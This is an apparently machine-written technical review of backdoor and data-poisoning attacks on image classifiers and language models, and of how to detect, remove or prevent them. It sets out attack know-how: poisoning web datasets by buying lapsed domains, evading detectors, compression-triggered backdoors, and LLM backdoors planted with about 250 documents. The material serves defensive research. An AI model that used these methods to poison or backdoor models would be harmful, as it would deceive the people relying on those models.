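Clean-label attacks pass label checks but are harder to carry out. Wang and colleagues' clean-label version of FTrojan succeeded on 97.7% of CIFAR-10 images, but it poisoned half of the target class and needed a stronger trigger, which lowered the poisoned images' PSNR from 40.9 to 36.0 decibels. Checking both images and labels therefore restricts the attacker more than checking either alone.

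### What image inspection can still do

No test of training images can recognise every kind of poison, because some poisoned images are genuine and only their labels have been changed. The assumption that altered images can be recognised by their strong high frequencies is also wrong. Smooth triggers lack these frequencies and still succeed more than 97% of the time, and low-frequency triggers succeed more than 99% of the time.

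A detector can presumably still learn to recognise altered images from suitable examples. A backdoored network that responds to a trigger on 99% of images, and almost never without it, has itself learned to tell triggered images from clean ones, so another network could learn to do the same. The defender's difficulty is the lack of examples, as it was with Kaneko's reconstruction method. Zeng and colleagues' improved detector suggests that examples of one well-hidden trigger can help a detector recognise others, but they tested this only on triggers made by blurring.

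The same reasoning is less certain for training images. If the attacker trains with a fainter trigger than the one used later, the network may learn it by combining weak evidence from hundreds of images, even though no single image is easy to recognise as poisoned. A filter that checks each image separately can't do this. It may therefore be more useful for checking images submitted to a finished classifier, because the attacker usually has to alter those images even if the backdoor was planted by changing only training labels.

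Researchers could measure how far inspection generalises by training a detector on several frequency-stealthy attacks and testing it on one left out of training. They should set the false alarm rate in advance, at 1% for example, and measure it on clean images from a different source. If the attacker has poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's images, the detector must catch more than 90% of them to leave fewer than 50. The researchers should then retrain the classifier on the remaining images and measure the attack success rate, since 50 poisoned images are sometimes enough to create a backdoor. Finally, they should repeat the test after letting an attacker with a copy of the detector redesign the trigger.

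## Whether a backdoor can be removed without being found

Redesigning a trigger to evade a detector doesn't help an attacker if the defender doesn't use a detector. If some treatment reliably removes backdoors, a defender can apply it to every classifier without first finding out which ones have a backdoor. The defender could then get a backdoor-free classifier even if the backdoor was undetectable.

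*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that backdoors can be removed without being found for some simple kinds of task. For photographs, defenders have only experimental methods. Many of these reduce the attack success rate to almost zero, but a few poisoned images are often enough to restore the backdoor.

### What it means to remove a backdoor securely

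Goldwasser and colleagues call the treatment a mitigator. It can query the suspect model $\tilde f$ and draw fresh labelled examples from the true distribution $D$ of the task. It must meet two conditions for every $\tilde f$ whose error on $D$ is below a stated level, even if an attacker designed it. The cleaned model must be accurate, and it must be almost indistinguishable from a model drawn from a "canonical" distribution $G_D$, which depends only on the task:

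$$\text{TV}\left(M(\tilde f, D),\; G_D\right) \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

Here $M(\tilde f, D)$ is the distribution of cleaned models, and TV is the total variation distance from the discussion of bagging. $G_D$ could, for example, be the range of models that honest training produces with different random numbers. The user gets practically the same distribution of cleaned models whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. A planted rule therefore can't survive cleaning, even if no one could have detected it.

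The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a small test set, but has to assume the task is the kind the mitigator was built for. Any fresh examples must also be free of poison.

This guarantee is a strong version of "no planted trigger", but it doesn't ensure "no working trigger" because the cleaned model may still have natural backdoors.

A defender could meet the definition by discarding the model and training a new one on trusted data, so a mitigator is useful only if it needs far fewer resources than that. A global mitigator produces a whole cleaned model, while a local one produces only the cleaned model's answer for one input, which can take far fewer resources.

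### Getting an answer without showing the model the input

Local mitigation builds on a technique from the 1980s, random self-reduction, which programmers can use to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. It is simplest for a linear function, which satisfies $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$. To evaluate $f(x)$, the defender picks a random $r$, queries the model at $x + r$ and at $r$, and subtracts:

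$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 255, with addition wrapping round so that 256 becomes 0, and the true function is $3x_1 + 5x_2$. For $x = (10, 20)$, the right answer is 130. With $r = (200, 250)$, the defender queries $x + r = (210, 14)$ and $r$. The model outputs 188 and 58, and the difference is 130.

The attacker may have planted a false answer at $(10, 20)$, but the defender has not queried that input. Each query on its own is equally likely to be any possible input, so it contains no information about $x$. If the model is wrong on 5% of all inputs, each query has a 5% chance of hitting a wrong answer, wherever the attacker put them. The difference between the two answers is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time. If the defender repeats this 21 times with new random numbers and takes the majority, the result is wrong fewer than two times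 in a million.

This also explains why the attacker may choose the input $x$ here, unlike in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied.

The method needs a change for real-valued inputs, which don't wrap round. If every value must lie between 0 and 1, $x + r$ may fall outside that range. Its distribution also depends on $x$, so an attacker could place errors where those queries are likely to land. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through $x$, chosen so that each point alone is evenly distributed over the allowed region. They extrapolate linearly from the model's answers at these points to estimate the answer at $x$, repeat this several times and take the median. The defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples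 at least proportional to $n$.

The drawback is that this method amplifies small errors. Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 and $x$ is at its centre. When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, nearly all the volume is close to the surface, so the two random points are typically about $1/n$ apart. Extending the line between them back to the centre multiplies any error in the model's answers by roughly $n$. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the right one, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the model's error on those inputs must be 61,440 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the final answer.

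A refined version reduces the growth to about $n^{0.9}$ if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another version handles polynomials of degree $d$ by querying $d + 1$ points on the line, but its errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$.

### Labels with a few large Fourier coefficients

The global mitigator is for tasks whose $n$ inputs each equal $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products:

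$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of input positions. The weights $\hat f(S)$ are the function's Fourier coefficients. A majority vote among three inputs, for instance, equals $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$. It has four coefficients of size $\tfrac12$, and all the others are zero.

The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely. It also assumes that the suspect model and a function $h$, whose non-zero coefficients all have size at least $\tau$, are each within $\tau/6$ of the true labels in root-mean-square distance. The two are therefore within $\tau/3$ of each other, and no single coefficient can differ by more than that. So a coefficient that is non-zero in $h$ has size at least $2\tau/3$ in the suspect model, and one that is zero in $h$ has size at most $\tau/3$.

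The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard cryptographic tool, can find all the large coefficients of a function by querying it. Because of the gap between $\tau/3$ and $2\tau/3$, it returns the same list of sets $S$ for every sufficiently accurate model, so the attacker can't add or remove a set. The defender then builds the cleaned model from this list, estimating the size of each coefficient from fresh labelled examples rather than from the suspect model.

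Mitigation can take much less time than learning. For a decision tree that applies at most $\log_2 n$ tests to an input, the mitigator's time grows like a fixed power of $n$, while the standard method for learning such functions from random examples takes time that grows like $n^{\log n}$, which is faster than any fixed power. But the suspect model has to be very accurate. Even for the majority vote, the theorem for two-class labels applies only if the model errs on at most $(\tau/12)^2 \approx 0.17\%$ of inputs.

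### Why photographs are out of reach

The Fourier coefficients here come from decomposing the labelling function, the rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The frequency spectrum in the previous section, which breaks up a single image into waves, gives no information about these coefficients.

Nobody has shown that photograph labels have this kind of structure. The theorems also assume inputs spread evenly over a whole region, which for images means mostly static. Adding random pixel values to a photograph of a cat also gives static, and there is no reason to expect an image classifier to be accurate on it. Adding a random photograph instead wouldn't help, because no known rule relates the label of a cat photograph blended with a truck photograph to the labels of the two originals.

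Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some assumption about the task is unavoidable. If the labels follow no pattern, the model's answer at one input doesn't help predict the answer at any other, so querying the model is no better than collecting labelled examples. Cleaning the model then takes about as much work as training a new one. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

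### Destroying the trigger in the image

Without such a theorem, a defender can alter every image before classifying it, in the hope of destroying any trigger. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) does this for users who can see only a model's predicted labels. It first shrinks the image by a random factor, averaging neighbouring pixels, and then enlarges it with a ready-made network that fills in plausible detail. If the predicted label changes, Lite-BD accepts the new one. Otherwise, it removes one frequency band at a time and checks whether the label changes. If no alteration changes the label, it treats the image as clean.

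Miah and Bi tested ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs. The table gives averages for the better of their two versions.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after | Triggered images labelled correctly, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 88.2% | 99.9% → 7.2% | 82.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.7% → 73.4% | 99.9% → 11.3% | 64.2% |
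| Traffic signs | 93.3% → 82.6% | 87.6% → 20.0% | 68.0% |

The defense clearly failed in some cases that the averages don't show. On traffic signs, the BadNets patch still succeeded on 54% of images and the LIRA attack on 52%. On CIFAR-10, SIG, which uses a striped pattern, succeeded on 36%. The two stages compensate for each other's weaknesses. In a separate run on 1,000 images, a low-frequency trigger still worked on 94% of images after shrinking and enlarging, but adding the frequency filter reduced this to 11%. The filter alone left BadNets at 98%.

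Lite-BD's rule also explains much of the lost accuracy. If an alteration changes the label of a clean image, Lite-BD uses the new label, although the first label was usually right.

In these tests, "removed" means that the original trigger fails on an altered image, though the model keeps its backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues object that randomised smoothing, a related defence, queries the model only on images close to the suspicious one, so an attacker can plant a rule that covers all of them. The same objection seems to apply here. The linear method avoids this problem by querying points that could be anywhere. All ten attacks in the tests were published before Lite-BD, so the results don't show how it would fare against an adaptive attacker.

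Image compression can have a similar effect by accident. JPEG and related formats save space by discarding fine detail, which is where many hidden triggers are. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed both clean and poisoned images before training a classifier on them. They used ResNet-18 and three datasets, one of them CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. "Removed" here means that training on the compressed data fails to install a working backdoor, again judged by the attack success rate:

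| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 42.3% | 32.7% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 72.3% | 79.0% |

Compression removes most of the effectiveness of FTrojan, which otherwise almost always works, but WaNet remains mostly effective, probably because it bends shapes slightly instead of adding fine detail. Li and colleagues also found that attackers who plan for compression can keep their attacks working. The low-frequency triggers that defeat spectrum-based detectors presumably also survive compression better, since compression preserves low frequencies best.

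### Repairing the network

A defender who has the model's weights can try to remove a backdoor by changing the model. Fine-tuning continues its training on a small set of clean images. Pruning switches off neurons that seem to contribute to the backdoor, like those Gu and colleagues found. A third repair, distillation, stopped BadNets but not DAR in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

Plain fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so training on more of them tends to change it little, and the loss does not penalise a rule that applies only to images with a trigger. Improved versions therefore push the weights further from where they started, or search for changes to the images that act like a trigger and train the network to ignore them.

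Researchers usually call a repair successful if the attack success rate falls to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. Two groups have questioned this criterion since 2024.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked at activations instead. They found the neurons in each layer that respond most to the trigger, then measured how similarly these neurons behave on triggered images in two networks. Let $S_{DA}$ be the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network, $S_{CA}$ that between a clean and the backdoored network, and $S_{AA}$ that of the backdoored network with itself. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over all $N$ layers of

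$$\frac{S_{DA} - S_{CA}}{S_{AA} - S_{CA}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. A layer whose three similarities were 0.85, 0.4 and 1 would score 0.75. Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high in repaired networks even when the attack success rate was near zero, and concluded that the backdoor was dormant.

The coefficient alone doesn't establish that. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, while the clean network was trained separately, so some of the similarity may come from this shared history. Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by showing that small changes to the original trigger make it work again, even when the attacker can only query the repaired model. This evidence, like that from Abad and colleagues' altered triggers, needs a comparison with a clean network.

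### Backdoors that return after slight retraining

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured how easily a repaired network relearns its backdoor. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 on it and applied five published repairs. They then retrained each network for five passes through 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. As a control, they did the same to a network that had never had a backdoor.

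The table gives attack success rates before and after the retraining. The image-specific trigger is a faint pattern that differs from image to image.

| Network | BadNets | Blended noise | Image-specific | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Pruning (ANP) | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 55% | 0.4% → 83% | 0.9% → 98% |
| Fine-tuning (I-BAU) | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94% | 2.5% → 99% |
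| Fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 79% | 4.8% → 72% | 3.1% → 98% |
| Fine-tuning (FST) | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 86% | 0.4% → 90% |
| Trigger reconstruction (BTI) | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 69% | 2.6% → 99.97% |
| Real trigger, correct labels | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |

For the blended trigger, a single poisoned image restored the backdoor in at least half of cases. All five repairs, which did not include distillation, would have passed the usual test, but none made the network behave like the control.

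The networks in the last row did stay repaired. Min and colleagues had fine-tuned them on images with the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels, which a defender can do only after finding the trigger. To see why this repair lasts, they mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored network:

$$W_t = (1 - t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{repaired}}$$

For most repairs, mixing the repaired weights with the backdoored ones raised the attack success rate above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. When the repair used the real trigger, the rate stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The usual repairs therefore seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, when a little training can still restore the backdoor.

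Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is meant to move the network further from the backdoored one. At each step, it calculates the correction for weights slightly closer to the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that correction to the current weights. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, PAM reduced the average attack success rate to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, retraining raised the image-specific trigger's success rate to 14%.

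PAM, however, trains on triggers that an earlier method has reconstructed from the model, so it depends on that method finding something close to the real trigger. If nobody could reconstruct the trigger, as with a digital signature, PAM would have nothing useful to train on.

An attacker often can't retrain a model that someone else is using, so Min and colleagues also tested small changes to triggered images, of at most 16 levels out of 255. These raised the attack success rate on repaired networks by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean networks. Part of this difference arises because they optimised the changes to fail on a network repaired with the real trigger, but it still shows that repaired networks differ from clean ones in a way an attacker can use. Changes optimised against one repair succeeded 32% of the time on average against the others, so the attacker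 doesn't need to know exactly which repair the defender chose.

These experiments used more poisoned data than many attacks need. Min and colleagues mostly avoided poisoning rates below 5% because many repairs have trouble removing the backdoor when very little of the data is poisoned. Their main tests therefore show how long a repair lasts when it works at first.

### Evidence of removal

The return of a backdoor after retraining is evidence of suppression only in comparison with a network that never had one, because any network will learn a trigger from enough poison. Min and colleagues note that ten BadNets images, instead of five, would already have raised the attack success rate of the clean network considerably. A fair test could use the same pairs of poisoned and clean networks as the comparison proposed earlier for planted and natural triggers, and apply the same repair $R$ to both.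 If $A_k$ is the attack success rate after retraining with $k$ poisoned images, the quantity to measure is

$$A_k\left(R(f_{\text{poisoned}})\right) - A_k\left(R(f_{\text{clean}})\right)$$

for a range of values of $k$, starting from zero. Repairing the clean network too matters because the repair itself may make a network easier or harder to teach. Min and colleagues' control had no repair.

If the backdoor is gone, the difference should be close to zero throughout. A negative difference at $k = 0$ would also be suspicious. When Min and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, one fine-tuning method left success rates of 0.07% to 0.08% for three attacks, about a tenth of the rate in the clean network. A network that avoids the attacker's label this consistently may still recognise the trigger.

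The same comparison should cover altered triggers, searched for with equal effort on both networks, and attackers who know the repair in advance. It is an experimental counterpart to the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, which requires that the cleaned model not depend on whether the supplier was honest. Unlike their proof, which covers every difference, experiments can rule out only the differences that someone looks for.

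The tests a defender needs depend on whether anyone will later change the model's weights. If not, the defender can tolerate a backdoor that returns only after retraining, and should mainly test altered triggers. If customers will fine-tune the model on images from the internet, a few poisoned images among them could restore the backdoor, so testing whether it returns after retraining matters as much as measuring the original attack success rate.

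## How much an attacker can poison, and which backdoors need no poisoned data

An attacker needs only a few poisoned images to restore a repaired backdoor or plant a new one, but must first get them into someone's training data. Most experiments skip this step and let the attacker edit the dataset directly. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that an outsider without such access could spend $60 a year or less to control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten web datasets they studied.

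### Buying a share of a web dataset

Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a label. Users download the images from the original websites. Some website owners let their domain names lapse, and whoever registers a lapsed name controls what every later download receives from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different images at the same address. They bought lapsed domains, logged the requests to them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

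They also estimated the share of each dataset that an attacker could buy for $1,000. To compare these shares with certificates, recall that bagging gives no guarantee once half of the bags contain an altered image. If the attacker controls a share $q$ of the dataset, the number of images in a bag, $k$, must therefore satisfy

$$(1-q)^k > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad k < \frac{0.69}{q}$$

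| Dataset | Images | Images that $1,000 buys, at least | Largest bag that could withstand this |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 747,000 | 690 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 204,000 | 1,390 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 14,400 | 580 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 2,640 | 870 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 610 | 110 |

On CIFAR-10, bagging with 1,000 images per bag tolerated at most 34 altered images across the dataset, or 0.07%. An attacker with $1,000 could exceed that share in four of these five datasets. Smaller bags would tolerate more altered images, but a model trained from scratch on 690 captioned photographs would recognise very little. Collecting more images doesn't help either, because this attacker's money buys a share of the dataset rather than a fixed number of images.

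A certificate could still help against an attacker who uses only a few hundred images. With bags of one million images from LAION-400M, a unanimous vote would tolerate about 280 altered images. The defender would have to train many models, each on one bag, which is expensive but not unreasonable.

An attacker who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions or labels. Putting a picture of a truck at an address labelled "ship" still has the same effect as mislabelling the truck, but the attacker needs enough addresses with a suitable label.

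Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify one particular photograph as a chosen class in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they made an image filter flag a chosen photograph as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The results show that so few images can affect a model of this size, but they don't show that so few can install a backdoor, because neither attack used a trigger.

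An attacker can also use Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles. They did not account for bans and limits on editing, which would lower the figure. This mostly threatens language models, although some image datasets also draw on Wikipedia.

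### What dataset maintainers changed

After the warning, six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, began to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image. The hash changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can recompute it and discard any image that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

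Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards many good images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. The others had changed since 2018, and legitimate websites often resize or recompress their images. Requiring exact matches would therefore discard 62% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that matches the original's perceptual hash.

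Hashes also protect only the people who check them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts did not check them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no image hashes.

Hashing also fails if an attacker takes over an image's address before the maintainer computes the hash, because the poisoned image will then pass every later check. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

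### How many poisoned examples are enough

The damage an attacker can do with 0.01% of a dataset depends on whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. That percentage is about 330 images in Conceptual Captions and about 41,000 in LAION-400M.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset, though large datasets did dilute a small attack. They tested CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures. When they poisoned 300 of the 3 million examples in Conceptual Captions, the trigger worked on about half of test images. They also trained on subsets of the data and measured how much the trigger increased the similarity between the network's representations of different images. With 300 poisoned examples, the effect was about equally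 strong whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75, it was just as strong up to one million examples but weaker at two and three million.

Three hundred images is close to the 330 that an attacker can buy for $60 in the same dataset. But Carlini and Terzis chose the captions as well as the images, so their result doesn't directly apply to an attacker who buys domains and controls only the images.

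The best-known evidence that an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

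Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the safety training that commercial models later go through, and further training on clean text weakened some of their backdoors.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what the backdoor has to do. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make a language model misuse software tools, over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, success became common.

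Ordinary image classifiers may show a similar pattern, because clean images don't penalise a rule about the trigger, so adding more of them should make little difference. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of training steps that include poison. An image classifier usually sees each image many times, so the number of poisoned images an attacker needs may depend on how many passes the trainer makes through the data. If trainers make fewer passes through larger datasets, an attacker may need more poisoned images.

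There is less direct evidence for classifiers. Earlier sections described CIFAR-10 backdoors that worked with 50 to 75 poisoned images, but also one trigger for which 50 were too few. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a comparison of attacks, poisoned 0.3% of the data, or 150 images, in most of its low-rate CIFAR-10 tests. It used 2%, or 1,000 images, for WaNet and BppAttack because networks had trouble learning such faint triggers from fewer. An attacker who hides the trigger better may therefore have to poison several times as many images.

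These experiments vary the trigger or the amount of poison while the dataset stays the same size. Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned examples fixed for language models while the clean data grew by a factor of 20 or more, but no published experiment seems to have done this for labelled image classifiers. It is therefore plausible but untested that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough for image classifiers, and the figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to them.

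### Can one image be enough?

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can install a backdoor even if the attacker hasn't seen the other training data. The proof uses a direction in the space of possible images about which the clean data contain almost no information, so one extreme example along it can determine how the model responds to that direction.

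For ordinary photographs, the condition in the proof is severe. For a linear classifier, the poisoned example must have a length of at least about

$$n\,\tau R$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples and $R$ is the greatest length that any of them can have, measured from an all-zero image. The number $\tau$ limits how closely any clean example lines up with the chosen direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size and a randomly chosen direction, a $\tau$ of about 0.09 is safe in 95% of cases. The poisoned example would then have to be about 4,400 times as long as the longest clean image. No valid picture comes close, because pixel values have a maximum.

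Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter examples worked every time in their tests, which included CIFAR-10. They did not study whether a defender could detect the poison, and a check on the range of pixel values would catch an example like the one in the calculation. The theorem still shows that a single example can be harmful. It also helps explain why certificates must assume that one altered image can completely change a model.

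### Whether anyone has done it

There seems to be no public record of a deployed image classifier confirmed to have a backdoor from poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning by searching for web domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, and it was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but could examine only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with at least one changed image. Their search also covered only split-view poisoning, and only up to 2022 or 2023.

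Companies might not notice an attack. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their models. Practice may have improved since then, but when an attacker uses a trigger, the result still looks like any other misclassified picture.

The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. It's somewhat better evidence that attackers haven't used backdoors openly and often, since someone would probably have traced at least one case. Attackers may have easier options. Someone who wants to fool a classifier once can look for an adversarial patch, and someone who wants to harm a company can steal its passwords.

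### Backdoors that clean data does not exclude

A supplier can plant a backdoor in several ways even if the dataset is clean. The first section described backdoors in hand-edited weights and in the network's structure, and a later section covered tampering with the random numbers used in training.

Attackers can also exploit the order of the training data, which trainers normally assume is random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues changed only this order. They arranged genuine, correctly labelled images so that the batches pushed the weights in roughly the direction that poisoned images would have, and the model learned behaviour that the attacker had chosen.

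Other backdoors appear only after the user compresses the model. Companies often do this to run a network on a phone or a camera, either by rounding its weights to fewer digits (quantization) or by setting many of them to zero (pruning). Both change the function that the network computes. If $f$ is the released network, $f_c$ the compressed one and $T$ the operation that adds the trigger, the attacker wants

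$$f(T(x)) = y \qquad \text{but} \qquad f_c(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}$$

where $y$ is the correct label. A buyer who searches the released network for a working trigger may find nothing, because the planted one doesn't work yet.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested three such attacks on CIFAR-10. In the pruning attack, the trigger succeeded on 0.40% of images before pruning and on 99.99% after half of the weights were removed. Clean accuracy also fell, from 90.9% to 81.7%, which a user might accept as a normal side effect of pruning. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) found that pruning 10% of the weights reliably activated a backdoor in most of the network types it tested. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) targets a pruning scheme that keeps two of every four weights, and its attack comes with a formal guarantee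 that pruning will activate the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues applied repairs to the released network and then compressed it. With the pruning attack, the trigger still worked on 83% of images after one common repair and on 76% after I-BAU, one of the fine-tuning methods that Min and colleagues tested. But MNP, an earlier repair designed for ordinary backdoors, reduced the average success rate across the three attacks to 2.1%, so the results only partly support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary repairs don't cover such backdoors.

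Their own method reduced it to 0.7% and preserved more clean accuracy. The method first identifies a suspected target class, then trains the network to keep that class's score well below the highest other score on clean images from other classes. This makes a trigger or a rounding error less likely to close the gap.

A more basic precaution is to test the exact model that will run on the device. A buyer who plans to prune a network should search for triggers after pruning and repeat the search if the compression settings change.

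### What provenance controls can guarantee

Provenance controls record where data and models came from. A digital signature on a dataset identifies who vouched for it and shows that it hasn't changed since, and hashes show the same for individual images. A training log records the program, the data, their order and the random numbers, so that someone else can repeat the training and compare the weights.

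| Where the tampering happens | Signed data and hashes | Repeating the logged training |
|---|---|---|
| Image replaced after signing | Detect it | Misses it if the rerun uses the same replacement |
| Image or label false from the start | Miss it | Misses it |
| Order of the data | Miss it | Detects a departure from the agreed order |
| Weights edited after training | Miss it | Detects it if the rerun is exact |
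| Structure of the network | Miss it | Misses it unless someone inspects the structure |
| Training that hides a backdoor until compression | Miss it | Misses it unless someone inspects the training program |

Exact reruns are hard because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which causes small rounding differences that grow during training. Two honest runs can therefore give different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone edited them. The supplier has to use slower settings that remove this variation, and the buyer has to pay for the training twice.

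These controls also depend on an honest signer. If an annotator adds 50 false labels before the maintainer signs the dataset, the signature will protect those labels along with the rest. Carlini and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for web data: accept an image and its caption only if they appear together on many independent sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the dataset would lose most of its rare images.

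Provenance is therefore most useful for narrowing down who could have planted a backdoor. A company that takes its own photographs of road signs, labels them twice and trains the network itself has excluded most outside attackers without checking the images for triggers. However, its classifier can still have natural backdoors, because these need no poisoned data.

### What NIST and the EU ask of developers

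Neither the main US guidance nor EU law requires a classifier to be backdoor-free. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) in 2025. It is voluntary guidance, so developers can't pass or fail it. It classifies attacks, including backdoor poisoning and model tampering, and describes defences such as filtering training data, reconstructing triggers and checking the hashes of downloads.

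Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. Pretrained components include a backdoored network that a developer downloads and fine-tunes, even if the developer's own data are clean.

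These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

Article 15 requires measures against poisoning but sets neither a maximum attack success rate nor a number of poisoned images that a model must withstand. A developer could probably comply by checking hashes, filtering the data and testing the finished model against known attacks, even though an adaptive attacker might get past all three.
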